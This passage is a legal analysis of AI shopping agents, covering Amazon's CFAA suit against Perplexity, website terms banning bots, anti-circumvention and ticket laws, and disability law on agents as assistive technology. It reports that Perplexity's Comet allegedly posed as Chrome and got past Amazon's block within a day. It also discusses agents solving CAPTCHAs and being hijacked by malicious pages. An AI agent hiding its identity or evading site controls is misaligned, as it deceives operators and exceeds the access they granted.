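A customer may be willing to share her shopping account with an agent and the company that makes it, but the shop may object. In the United States, Amazon has tried to keep agents out by using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and the terms of use that customers accept when they open an account.

### Whose permission counts

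Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding financial or national-security data. It later extended the law to any computer used in interstate commerce, which in practice includes the computers that run every online shop. Judge Milan Smith sets out this history in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the first appeals-court decision on how the law applies to AI agents. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer covered by the law "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. A company can also sue if a violation costs it at least $5,000 in a year.

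A blind customer may give an agent permission to use her account, but the shop that owns the server may have refused the agent access. Courts had considered similar conflicts before AI agents existed.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the company Power gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held Power liable. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, summarises the ruling as meaning that a website can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their login details with it. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box. The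 borrower needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the building.

Later decisions narrowed the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a number plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit decided that copying public web pages was probably not access "without authorization". That ruling is of little help to an agent shopping through a password-protected account, for which *Power Ventures* remained the closest precedent.

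### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute began a year before the lawsuit, according to a letter from Amazon's lawyer, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had a deal. The following summer, Amazon found that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was using customers' own Amazon accounts.

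Browsers identify themselves to each website with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Amazon claims that Perplexity's Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't tell the agent from an ordinary customer. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to avoid the block.

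Amazon sued Perplexity in early November. Its complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), compares Perplexity to a burglar whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon wanted Perplexity to have its Comet agent identify itself and to respect any limits Amazon set, which could include a complete ban.

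On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon while the case continued, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. She had called it a close decision. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", so in her view the customer's permission was not enough. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

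#### Who "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. They held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't need authorisation under the CFAA, and they did not decide whose permission counts.

The reasoning depends on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks it for a kettle:

1. Comet runs on her computer and loads Amazon's page there.
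2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The agent clicks the button, and the customer's computer sends the request to Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges relied on a description in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and several other organisations, and concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the agent's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

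Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible for the agent's actions because Perplexity's servers choose each step. It contrasted Comet with Apple's browser, Safari, which it said mostly displays pages. Perplexity replied that Safari also fills in addresses and card details, and that the agent has no intentions beyond what the user asks for. The judges agreed with Amazon that the agent does more than collect data passively, but concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, "by themselves", amount to entering Amazon's computers.

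The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so the rule applies even in civil cases. Smith warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. Under that interpretation, a blind person who used Comet to shop on Amazon could in theory have been an accomplice to a federal crime.

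Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. It argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers who chose to use an agent might not blame Amazon for that. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

#### What happened to *Power Ventures*

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. In that 2016 case, the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. In the new case, the judges examined whether there was access in the first place.

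Cooley offers a technical explanation for the difference, which is that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, while Comet's requests to Amazon pass through the customer's computer. This helps reconcile the two cases, although Smith's opinion relies more on the unexamined assumption than on any comparison of the two systems. A company whose own computers enter a customer's account may still need permission from both the customer and the website.

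That makes the location of the browser important.

| Where the agent's browser runs | Examples | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's computer, with instructions from a company's servers | Comet, Claude in Chrome | The user probably accesses the website, if the product works as Comet does |
| On the company's computer | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Undecided, and *Power Ventures* is a greater threat |
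| On the user's computer, with a local model | Screen Agent | The maker has the strongest case, because it sends no instructions |

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This design also happens to be better for screen-reader users, who may be unable to read a page in a remote browser.

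#### What the court left open

The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, so they made no final finding. They didn't address what would happen if an AI company exercised more control over its agent. They also left open other kinds of claim and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its contracts with customers.

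On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw's Yona (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers do more than the judges believed, it might also revive the hacking claim, because the ruling covers only the facts before the court.

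### The shop's right to refuse

Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon argues that it can't manage security risks from an agent that hides its identity. It also complains that Comet doesn't offer customers the option to add an item to an existing delivery, but customers who couldn't otherwise order could reasonably accept that disadvantage. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

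Publishers have a different reason to support Amazon. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group, argued in a brief that a bot that gets into a protected website by misidentifying itself has no authorisation, and that such bots harm publishers. A newspaper might want to let subscribers read its articles without letting an AI company collect them through a subscriber's account. It can't easily do this if the agent looks like Chrome.

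The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warns in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's theory is not specific to AI and would apply to any software that automates what a logged-in user does with a page. The ACLU's examples include screen readers, extensions that change text spacing or turn on dark mode, and pop-up blockers that protect people with photosensitive epilepsy.

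The ACLU's warning is more convincing for tools that act on a page or send data from it than for a traditional screen reader that only reads the page aloud. A shop has little reason to sue the maker of a screen reader, and Amazon's lawyers distinguished between displaying a page and acting on it. That distinction doesn't protect voice control, which presses buttons, or the screen readers that now send product images to an AI company for a description. If Amazon had won, a shop could have sent the maker of such a tool a letter withdrawing permission and then threatened it with a federal hacking claim.

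In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer, because website operators need the power to fend off attacks but tend to claim more control than they need. For a disabled customer, the best compromise would let a shop act against an agent that causes damage, but not ban agents just because it prefers people to see its recommendations.

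### What websites' terms prohibit

Many terms of use ban automated access in broad language that predates AI agents. Newer clauses name agents directly.

| Website | Rule |
|---|---|
| Amazon | No "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools", and AI agents must identify themselves |
| eBay, from February 2026 | No "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" or automated ordering "without human review", unless eBay has given permission |
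| Ticketmaster | No automated software for searching for, reserving or buying tickets |
| US Social Security Administration | Nobody may create an online account for another person, even with that person's written permission |

The Amazon quotation comes from The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*, and the rule on identification comes from Kaba's letter. US banks commonly forbid customers to share their passwords, and this covers typing a password into a chat with an agent. None of the rules in the table makes an exception for assistive technology.

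The older wording is open to argument. Amazon's ban on "extraction tools" fits software that copies thousands of prices better than an agent that buys one kettle. eBay's clause is much clearer. Asking the customer to approve each order might satisfy its wording on human review, but the clause also bans "buy-for-me agents" by name.

The Social Security rule concerns people who act for someone else. A blind applicant who uses an agent to open her own account could argue that she is creating it herself with a tool. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning supports that argument, but the judges were interpreting the CFAA, so the Social Security Administration would not have to accept it.

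#### Blocks and account closures

Websites usually respond to unwanted agents with a technical block. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

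The block applies equally to a customer who uses Muse for convenience and one who can't operate the checkout. Disability law determines whether that is discrimination. Automatic detection could also block someone who uses a switch device without an agent, as a CAPTCHA service might.

Amazon's terms also let it close accounts at its discretion. Losing an account could be much worse than having an order blocked, because the customer may lose her order history and saved addresses, and possibly her e-books and audiobooks. Customers who depend on deliveries because they can't easily get to a shop have the most to lose, so the threat of closure could stop them from using an agent.

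#### Could a shop sue the customer?

The Ninth Circuit concluded that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. This protects Perplexity, but Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against customers.

A hacking claim against an ordinary customer looks weak. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The judges in the Amazon case also doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with Comet. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* similarly argues that the law was never meant for breaches of contract. The risk would be greater for someone who returned under a false name after Amazon closed their account.

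A claim for breach of contract is easier to make than one under computer-access law, but it is hardly worth bringing against one customer. The shop would have to show what the breach had cost it, and an agent that buys a kettle at the listed price costs it very little. Blocking the agent or closing the customer's account is quicker and cheaper.

Contract claims are a greater risk to companies. hiQ, which had won its argument about public pages under the CFAA, later lost to LinkedIn for breaching its user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. hiQ had also used fake profiles, so its breach was more serious than that of an agent working in a real customer's account. But a judgment of that size could shut down a small accessibility project.

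A shop might also claim trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that electronic messages are a trespass only if they damage a computer system or impair its operation. An agent that makes forty clicks to order groceries wouldn't do that, but thousands of agents repeatedly reloading the same page might.

### Getting past a technical barrier

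The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 separately bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools designed to do so. A shop's photographs and product descriptions are usually protected by copyright, so a barrier that restricts access to them may count as such a measure. WSGR Data Advisor lists claims under this law among those that the Amazon ruling leaves open.

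In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal court in California found that Ticketmaster was likely to win its claim that RMG's software, which helped brokers buy scarce tickets, illegally bypassed its CAPTCHA. Goldman contrasts this case with Amazon's because RMG was held responsible even though, as he understands the facts, its customers operated the software. An agent maker that avoids liability under the CFAA could therefore still be liable for a CAPTCHA solver.

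An agent takes less legal risk by logging in than by solving a CAPTCHA. A New York federal court decided in 2004 that using someone else's password without permission did not circumvent the password system, since the system worked as its owner intended. A California court took a stricter view in 2010. Neither case involved an agent entering a customer's own password on the customer's behalf. That customer has a better argument than someone using another person's password.

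#### The exemption for assistive technology

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can allow exceptions to the ban on circumventing copy protection. One exception covers e-books, other electronic text and published sheet music when copy protection blocks read-aloud functions or interferes with a screen reader or other assistive technology. The current version runs from October 2024 to October 2027. It is open to people who can't read print because of a visual or reading disability, and to people who can't hold a book or turn its pages because of a physical disability.

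The user must have obtained the copy lawfully, and the copyright owner must have received the normal price where payment is due. Organisations that serve people with print disabilities can also use the exemption, under separate conditions.

If a blind reader buys a novel that her screen reader can't open because of its copy protection, she may remove the protection to listen to the book. The exemption that allows this covers only reading the text of electronic books she has bought, so it gives her no right to have an agent solve a picture CAPTCHA when she buys groceries online.

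The exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. It doesn't allow anyone to distribute the tool she needs, so it helps her only if she can find or write one. A broader exemption for checkouts and forms would have the same weakness unless Congress changed the ban on distributing tools.

### Buying tickets with an agent

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which took effect in December 2016, covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It bans circumventing a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep buyers in the correct order. It also bans knowingly selling tickets obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act. The law has an exception for security research but none for disability.

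The law was a response to resellers, but under its wording a buyer can break it without reselling tickets or exceeding the purchase limit. A blind fan might ask an agent to buy two tickets, for herself and a friend, when the limit is four. If the agent waits its turn in the online queue and leaves the CAPTCHA to her, it probably hasn't circumvented anything. If it solves the CAPTCHA or skips the queue, it could break the law. The authorities have little reason to pursue her, but a company that offered the feature to millions would run a much greater risk.

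British and EU ticket laws are more closely aimed at resale.

| Law | What it bans | Does it reach a fan whose agent buys two seats to use? |
|---|---|---|
| US BOTS Act | Circumventing measures that enforce limits or queue order, and knowingly selling the tickets | Possibly, if the agent solves a test or skips the queue |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Using software to buy more tickets than the limit allows, for financial gain | No |
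| EU consumer law | Reselling tickets that a trader bought by using automated means to evade purchase limits | No |

British and EU ticket laws address the harm that worries fans and venues without banning the software itself. A ticket seller's terms can still ban agents, so a fan who uses one could lose her tickets even if she has broken no ticket law.

### Computer-access law in Britain and the EU

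Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function while intending to get access one knows is unauthorised. The offence does not depend on whose server contacts the website, so the argument that succeeded for Perplexity might not work as well in Britain. Access is unauthorised unless the person controls that kind of access or has consent from someone who does. A shop would say it controls access to its system. The customer would reply that the shop has given her access to her account and that the agent is only her tool. Prosecutors would also have to prove that she or the agent's maker knew the access was unauthorised, which would be much easier after a pop-up like Amazon's.

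A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" if the person gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble states that breaking a website's terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. A customer who ignores a clause banning agents is therefore unlikely to commit a crime under the directive, but the answer is less clear if the agent solves a CAPTCHA or evades a block.

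In Europe, websites can still restrict use by contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that an airline could use its terms to restrict the copying of flight data even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected it. Consumers can challenge unfair terms, and a disabled customer might make the new argument that a total ban on agents is unfair if they can't use the website without one.

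Legislators can settle the question of permission directly, as they have in banking. British and EU banks generally can't refuse access to a regulated payment service that the customer has authorised. Those services must register with a regulator, identify themselves to the bank and meet security rules. Shops have no such duty towards agents, and a small developer might struggle to meet similar requirements. But for a blind customer, such a duty would be more dependable than the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which protects an agent's maker from one type of claim but doesn't require the shop to give the agent access.

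## What disability law requires of websites and agent makers

Disability law may help a customer more than the Ninth Circuit's ruling does, because it can require a business to change its rules for someone who can't otherwise use its service.

### The duties now in force

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 has separate parts for state and local governments (Title II) and businesses open to the public (Title III). Three of its tests matter most for websites:

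- Effective communication means communicating with disabled people as well as with everyone else. An organisation may have to provide an "auxiliary aid", such as Braille or a page that works with a screen reader.
- Reasonable modification means changing a policy when a disabled person needs the change to use the service. An organisation can refuse if the change would fundamentally alter what it offers.
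- Undue burden is a defence against providing an aid that would cause significant difficulty or expense, given the organisation's resources. The organisation must then offer a cheaper aid if one would work.

A public body must give "primary consideration" to the aid the disabled person asks for, but a business can choose which aid to provide, as long as it works.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty for websites | Main limit |
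|---|---|---|---|
| ADA, Title II | US state and local governments | Effective communication now, a WCAG standard later | Undue burden or fundamental alteration |
| ADA, Title III | US businesses open to the public | Effective communication and reasonable modifications | Undue burden or fundamental alteration |
| European Accessibility Act, applied since 28 June 2025 | Online shops, consumer banks and some other services in the EU | Pages and payment steps that people can perceive, operate and understand | Disproportionate burden or fundamental alteration; very small service companies are exempt |
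| Equality Act 2010 | Anyone serving the public in Great Britain | Reasonable adjustments, planned before a disabled customer asks | The adjustment would be unreasonable |

The Title II standard is WCAG 2.1 at level AA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026). Governments with a population of 50,000 or more were due to meet it by 24 April 2026, but four days before that deadline the Department of Justice (2026) extended it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts have until 26 April 2028. These dates could change again, since the department also signalled a further review of the requirements, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* (2026). In May, the National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation,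 sued over the delay, as Access Information News (2026) reported. Governments' general duty to communicate effectively applies in the meantime.

Businesses have no equivalent technical standard, and the department's work on one is "paused indefinitely", according to Palamountain (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, courts also disagree about which websites Title III covers because Congress had physical businesses in mind. Reid (2024) criticises the usual approach of treating a website as a metaphorical "place". The Ninth Circuit applies Title III to a pizza chain's website because the site is connected to the chain's restaurants. In 2015 the same court rejected a deaf woman's ADA claim against eBay, which had no such premises.

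### Must a shop that bans bots admit one customer's agent?

Suppose a woman with very little hand movement buys her groceries with a single switch. An order takes her ten minutes, exactly as long as the shop holds her delivery slot. If an agent prepares the order, she needs about 90 seconds to check and approve it.

A supermarket chain bans AI agents and blocks one used by a disabled customer. She asks for an exception under which the agent would run in her own browser, identify itself, place one order a week and wait for her approval each time.

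No court appears to have ruled on a request like this. The closest precedents concern golf carts and Segways. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), a golfer with a circulatory disorder wanted to use a cart in tournaments where players had to walk. The US Supreme Court held that the organisers had to let him, because walking was not essential to the game. It also said they should have considered his circumstances instead of relying on a general rule.

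In *Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012), a woman with muscular dystrophy wanted to use a Segway at Disneyland, which allowed wheelchairs and scooters. Disney argued that a Segway wasn't "necessary" because she could get around in a wheelchair. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading of the word and held that Disney had to consider how other guests used the park and take reasonable steps to give her a similar experience. Disney could still ban Segways if it proved they were unsafe there.

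These cases give the switch user a good argument. Pressing buttons by hand is no more essential to buying milk than walking is to golf, and one agent placing one approved order a week puts little burden on the shop. Cloud Four's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* quotes Apple's Safari browser team, which treats an agent acting for a user as in effect "assistive technology" that websites shouldn't single out.

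The shop's best reply is that it can remove the obstacle another way, such as by holding her slot for 30 minutes or adding a button that repeats last week's order. If that worked as well for her, she would have a weaker claim to an exception for the agent. The shop could also point to risks that a golf cart doesn't pose. A malicious page could take over the agent while it is logged in, and resellers might claim to be disabled to get the same exception.

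US rules on mobility devices offer a model for handling false claims of disability. A business must generally admit Segways and similar vehicles that disabled people use to get around, unless it can show a safety problem. It may ask for "credible assurance" that the visitor needs the device because of a disability, but it may not ask what the disability is. A shop could ask the switch user for similar assurance that she needs the agent, record the exception on her account, and limit the agent to that account.

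| The facts | Her claim under the ADA |
|---|---|
| The checkout doesn't work with a switch and the shop offers no other way to order | Strong |
| The checkout works, but the delivery slot expires before she finishes | Good, although the shop could extend the time instead |
| The checkout works without a time limit, but takes her ten minutes | Uncertain, and dependent on how far a court follows the Disney ruling |
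| The agent hides its identity or solves CAPTCHAs meant for people | Weak, if the shop offers her an accessible test |
| The shop exists only online | Dependent on the court, because of the disagreement over Title III |

In Britain, she wouldn't have to show that the website is connected to a physical shop. She would argue that the ban is a practice that puts people like her at a "substantial disadvantage", which the Equality Act defines as more than minor or trivial. The shop must think about such customers in advance. A court would weigh how well the exception works, how practical it is and what it costs.

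The European Accessibility Act requires covered services to adapt their policies and practices to disabled people's needs and to work with assistive technology. Its definition of assistive technology includes software that compensates for an impairment, and an agent fits that wording. A shop could argue that the drafters meant tools such as screen readers. The fact that many people use the same agent for convenience doesn't settle much, because people without disabilities also use voice control and magnifiers. The Act mainly sets standards for services, so a request for an individual exception may depend on national law.

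### Can a website rely on agents instead of fixing its pages?

An online shop with unlabelled buttons might argue in its defence that a blind customer's agent could have pressed them. The strongest version of this argument starts from the fact that accessibility law already relies on software that customers bring. A website doesn't have to read itself aloud, because blind visitors have screen readers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services* reports that some commentators also want website owners to be free to choose among accessibility options. If agents become as dependable and common as screen readers, it will be harder to explain why the law should ignore them.

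Agents are not yet dependable enough to support the defence that disabled customers could have used one. In AudioEye's test, agents failed most tasks on the site with the most accessibility problems, so the defence would be weakest for the shops most likely to use it. Customers would also have to pay for the agent. If it cost $20 a month, they would spend $240 a year to use a checkout that is free for everyone else, while the ADA forbids businesses to charge disabled customers extra for the aids it requires. And a shop that bans agents in its terms can hardly claim that customers should have used one.

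UsableNet's *AI Will Be a Win for Blind Users* argues that ADA compliance depends on the website itself, so a customer with the most basic screen reader has the same right to sue as one with the latest AI. UsableNet sells accessibility services, so it benefits if businesses believe this. The article also slightly overstates the point, because courts have been willing to consider alternatives to an accessible website.

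#### Telephone lines

Businesses most often suggest a telephone line as the alternative to an accessible website. Guillermo Robles, a blind man, sued Domino's because he couldn't order a pizza with his screen reader. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether a phone line could be enough, because nobody had examined how well it worked. Two years later, a lower court found that Robles had twice waited on hold for more than 45 minutes, and ruled that the phone line was no substitute for the website.

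The Justice Department once accepted that a staffed phone line might sometimes satisfy the ADA, although it doubted that one would provide equal access. When it drafted its rule for government websites, it said it no longer believed phone lines could realistically provide equal access, because using them takes more steps and often involves waiting.

Amazon runs a phone line for disabled customers. The American Council of the Blind complained in its *2026 Resolutions* (July 2026) that the line's staff often couldn't describe products accurately, and that customers had bought the wrong things as a result. Callers sometimes also had to prove who they were by opening a link in a text message and finding a button on a web page, which is especially hard on the phone they are calling from. The council had discussed these problems with Amazon for about a year without reaching a solution. A wrong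 description causes much the same trouble whether it comes from a person or an agent, so human help is not automatically safer.

For government websites, the new rule is more precise. A public body can use a different design if it is at least "substantially equivalent" in accessibility and usability. The rule also excuses a departure from WCAG if it has so little effect that disabled people can still do the same things with substantially equivalent timeliness, privacy, independence and ease of use. An agent that reliably renewed a parking permit might do well on timeliness, but it would do worse on privacy if it sent the resident's medical certificate to an AI company that other residents don't have to deal with.

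#### Accessibility overlays

An accessibility overlay is software that a website's owner adds to make pages more accessible without rewriting them. The owner typically pastes one line of code into the site. On each visit, that line loads a program that looks for faults and changes the page in the visitor's browser, but the faults remain in the site's own code. The program may add a guessed label, such as "Shopping basket" for a picture of a basket, or a menu for larger text and stronger contrast.

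The company accessiBe claimed that its overlay, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the claim was false and that the product failed to fix basic parts of some pages, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused the company of presenting paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC's final order in April 2025 bars it from making such compliance claims without evidence.

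That case was about deceptive advertising, so it didn't decide whether a website with an overlay violates the ADA. It matters for agents mainly because an agent maker that promised shops legal compliance would face the same demand for evidence. Disability organisations objected to more than the advertising. The NFB condemned accessiBe's practices in 2021, and blind users complained that overlays interfered with their screen readers. The payroll company ADP agreed in a 2022 settlement with a San Francisco organisation for blind people that overlays like those of accessiBe and AudioEye would not be enough to make its products accessible.

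Neither overlays nor agents fix a website's faults, but they differ in who controls them. In meeting minutes published by W3C (2025), one participant argued that changes to suit an individual are best made on the user's side, ideally by the browser. Another pointed out that users want the same preferences on every website and device. An agent in the user's own browser can work this way. Website owners choose overlays, and visitors may find that their usual keyboard commands work differently from site to site.

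| Substitute for a working page | Who chooses it | Who pays | A recorded problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | The business | The business | Waits of more than 45 minutes at Domino's |
| Overlay | The business | The business | Menus, headings and images that stayed inaccessible, according to the FTC |
| The shop's own agent | The business | The business | Innosearch's CoBrowse left the checkout to the customer when Watson tried it |
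| The customer's agent | The customer | The customer | 31% of tasks completed on the worst site in AudioEye's test |

If a shop provides an agent at no charge and the agent reliably completes purchases, it might one day count as effective communication under Title III. The shop has a much weaker defence if it points to an agent the customer could have bought, and a weaker one still in the EU, where the Accessibility Act sets requirements for the website itself.

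### Must the agent itself be accessible?

An agent can hardly serve as assistive technology if its own buttons have no labels. Double Tap marked down ChatGPT Atlas for this fault. Whether unlabeled buttons break the law depends largely on who provides the agent and to whom.

| Situation | Law | Must the agent be accessible? |
|---|---|---|
| A US city offers an agent on its website | ADA, Title II | Yes, and it must meet WCAG from 2027 or 2028 |
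| A US federal agency buys one | Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act | Generally yes |
| A US employer makes staff use one | ADA, Title I | The employer must accommodate disabled staff |
| A phone sold in the US comes with an agentic browser | 2010 law on communications technology | Blind people must be able to use the browser's functions, if that is achievable |
| A company sells an agent to the US public | ADA, Title III | Courts would probably disagree |
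| A company sells one in the EU | European Accessibility Act | Partly: the Act covers operating systems and online selling, but doesn't name browsers |
| A company offers one in Great Britain | Equality Act | Probably, as a service to the public |

Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Extends Public Entities’ Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility* (2026) notes that the DOJ's accessibility rule also covers services provided through third parties. A city therefore can't avoid its accessibility duty by buying the agent from someone else.

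For agents on general sale in the US, the maker's best argument is that Title III regulates access to a business, not the design of its products. A bookshop, for example, has to admit blind customers but doesn't have to stock Braille books. A user could reply that an agent is a continuing service rather than a product, since the company's servers determine every click. That is true of most agents, but a user in the Ninth Circuit would still have to connect the service to a physical place.

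In the EU, a company that sells subscriptions online must at least make the sign-up and payment pages accessible. If customers can complete purchases inside the agent, the agent may count as an online selling service. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt, which would cover many small accessibility projects. The EU's AI Act will add an accessibility duty for "high-risk" systems, but an ordinary shopping agent is unlikely to be one. It is less clear whether Britain's Equality Act applies to a foreign company with no British office.

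Making an agent accessible costs money, and a student developer could reasonably ask not to face the same demands as Google. The legal standards of "undue burden" and "reasonable adjustment" already allow for that difference. A large company that can build an agent to operate other people's websites would find it hard to argue that it can't afford to label the buttons in its own interface.

Existing standards cover only part of what a user needs. WCAG 2.1 requires that a screen reader be able to announce status messages, such as "Adding milk to the basket", without the user having to look for them. It also limits how quickly an approval prompt may expire. It doesn't require the message to be true, or the agent to ask before choosing between two kinds of milk. W3C wrote guidelines for browsers and similar programs, but according to W3C minutes, they never became binding as a standard does.

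### What blind people's organisations have asked for

As of their 2026 conventions, the two largest US organisations of blind people had not taken a formal position on agents that operate websites. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed 16 resolutions on 7 July, several about AI or inaccessible websites. One calls on companies that make AI coding tools to ensure that blind people can read every suggestion, review every change and operate every control. It also demands that the code these tools write meet WCAG 2.2 by default. The first demand would apply equally to shopping agents, because their users also need to review proposed actions before accepting them.

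In another resolution, the NFB condemns hCaptcha's accessibility cookie. It reports that registration can involve codes sent by text message, and that the cookie often fails without an error message. It wants websites to consider background tests, such as proof of work, instead of visual or audio challenges and cookies. Such tests would also let many agents through, although the resolution doesn't mention agents.

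In a resolution on health services, the NFB demands "equally effective accessible alternatives without penalty, delay, or inferior service". By that standard, a slow or unreliable agent would not be an acceptable replacement for a working patient portal. Members also want the pages themselves fixed, and the NFB called on the Justice Department to bring the rule for government into force immediately and write one for businesses.

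The American Council of the Blind's July resolutions don't mention agents either. In Lamb's article on standards for agents, the council's former president Dan Spoone complained that developers always add accessibility afterwards, so "we never catch up". He asked whether blind people could be equal or ahead this time. Lamb, who has worked with the council, wants developers to consult blind technologists who already build with AI and, separately, other blind people who may not know that AI is involved. Neither organisation speaks for people who use switches or voice control, so their silence on handovers and approval times is little evidence of what those users want.

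### Websites built for agents

Businesses now have a commercial reason to improve the accessibility tree. *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) quotes OpenAI telling website owners that its Atlas browser used ARIA, the attributes that supply names and roles to screen readers. OpenAI added that making a site more accessible helps the agent understand it. Lamb calls accessibility and readiness for agents "largely the same engineering problem". If a shop labels its basket icon for agents, a blind customer using a screen reader hears the label too.

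Lamb acknowledges that people also need plain language and a manageable pace, which agents don't. *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* argues that the needs of people and agents overlap less than they seem to, because screen-reader users need not only text but also headings and sections they can jump between, and links that make sense out of context.

Google's Lighthouse, which scores web pages, now has a score for agents that reuses 33 of its accessibility checks. Cerovac (2026) lists them in *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?*. The checks cover only some of what disabled visitors need, and comparing the two shows which repairs a shop could skip without lowering its agent score.

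| Feature of the page | Counts towards the agent score? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Names on buttons and form fields | Yes | Screen-reader and voice-control users |
| Valid ARIA roles and states | Yes | Screen-reader users |
| Descriptions of ordinary product photographs | No | Blind people |
| Headings in a logical order | No | Screen-reader users |
| Enough contrast between text and background | No | People with low vision |
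| Buttons large enough to hit | No | People with tremor or limited hand control |

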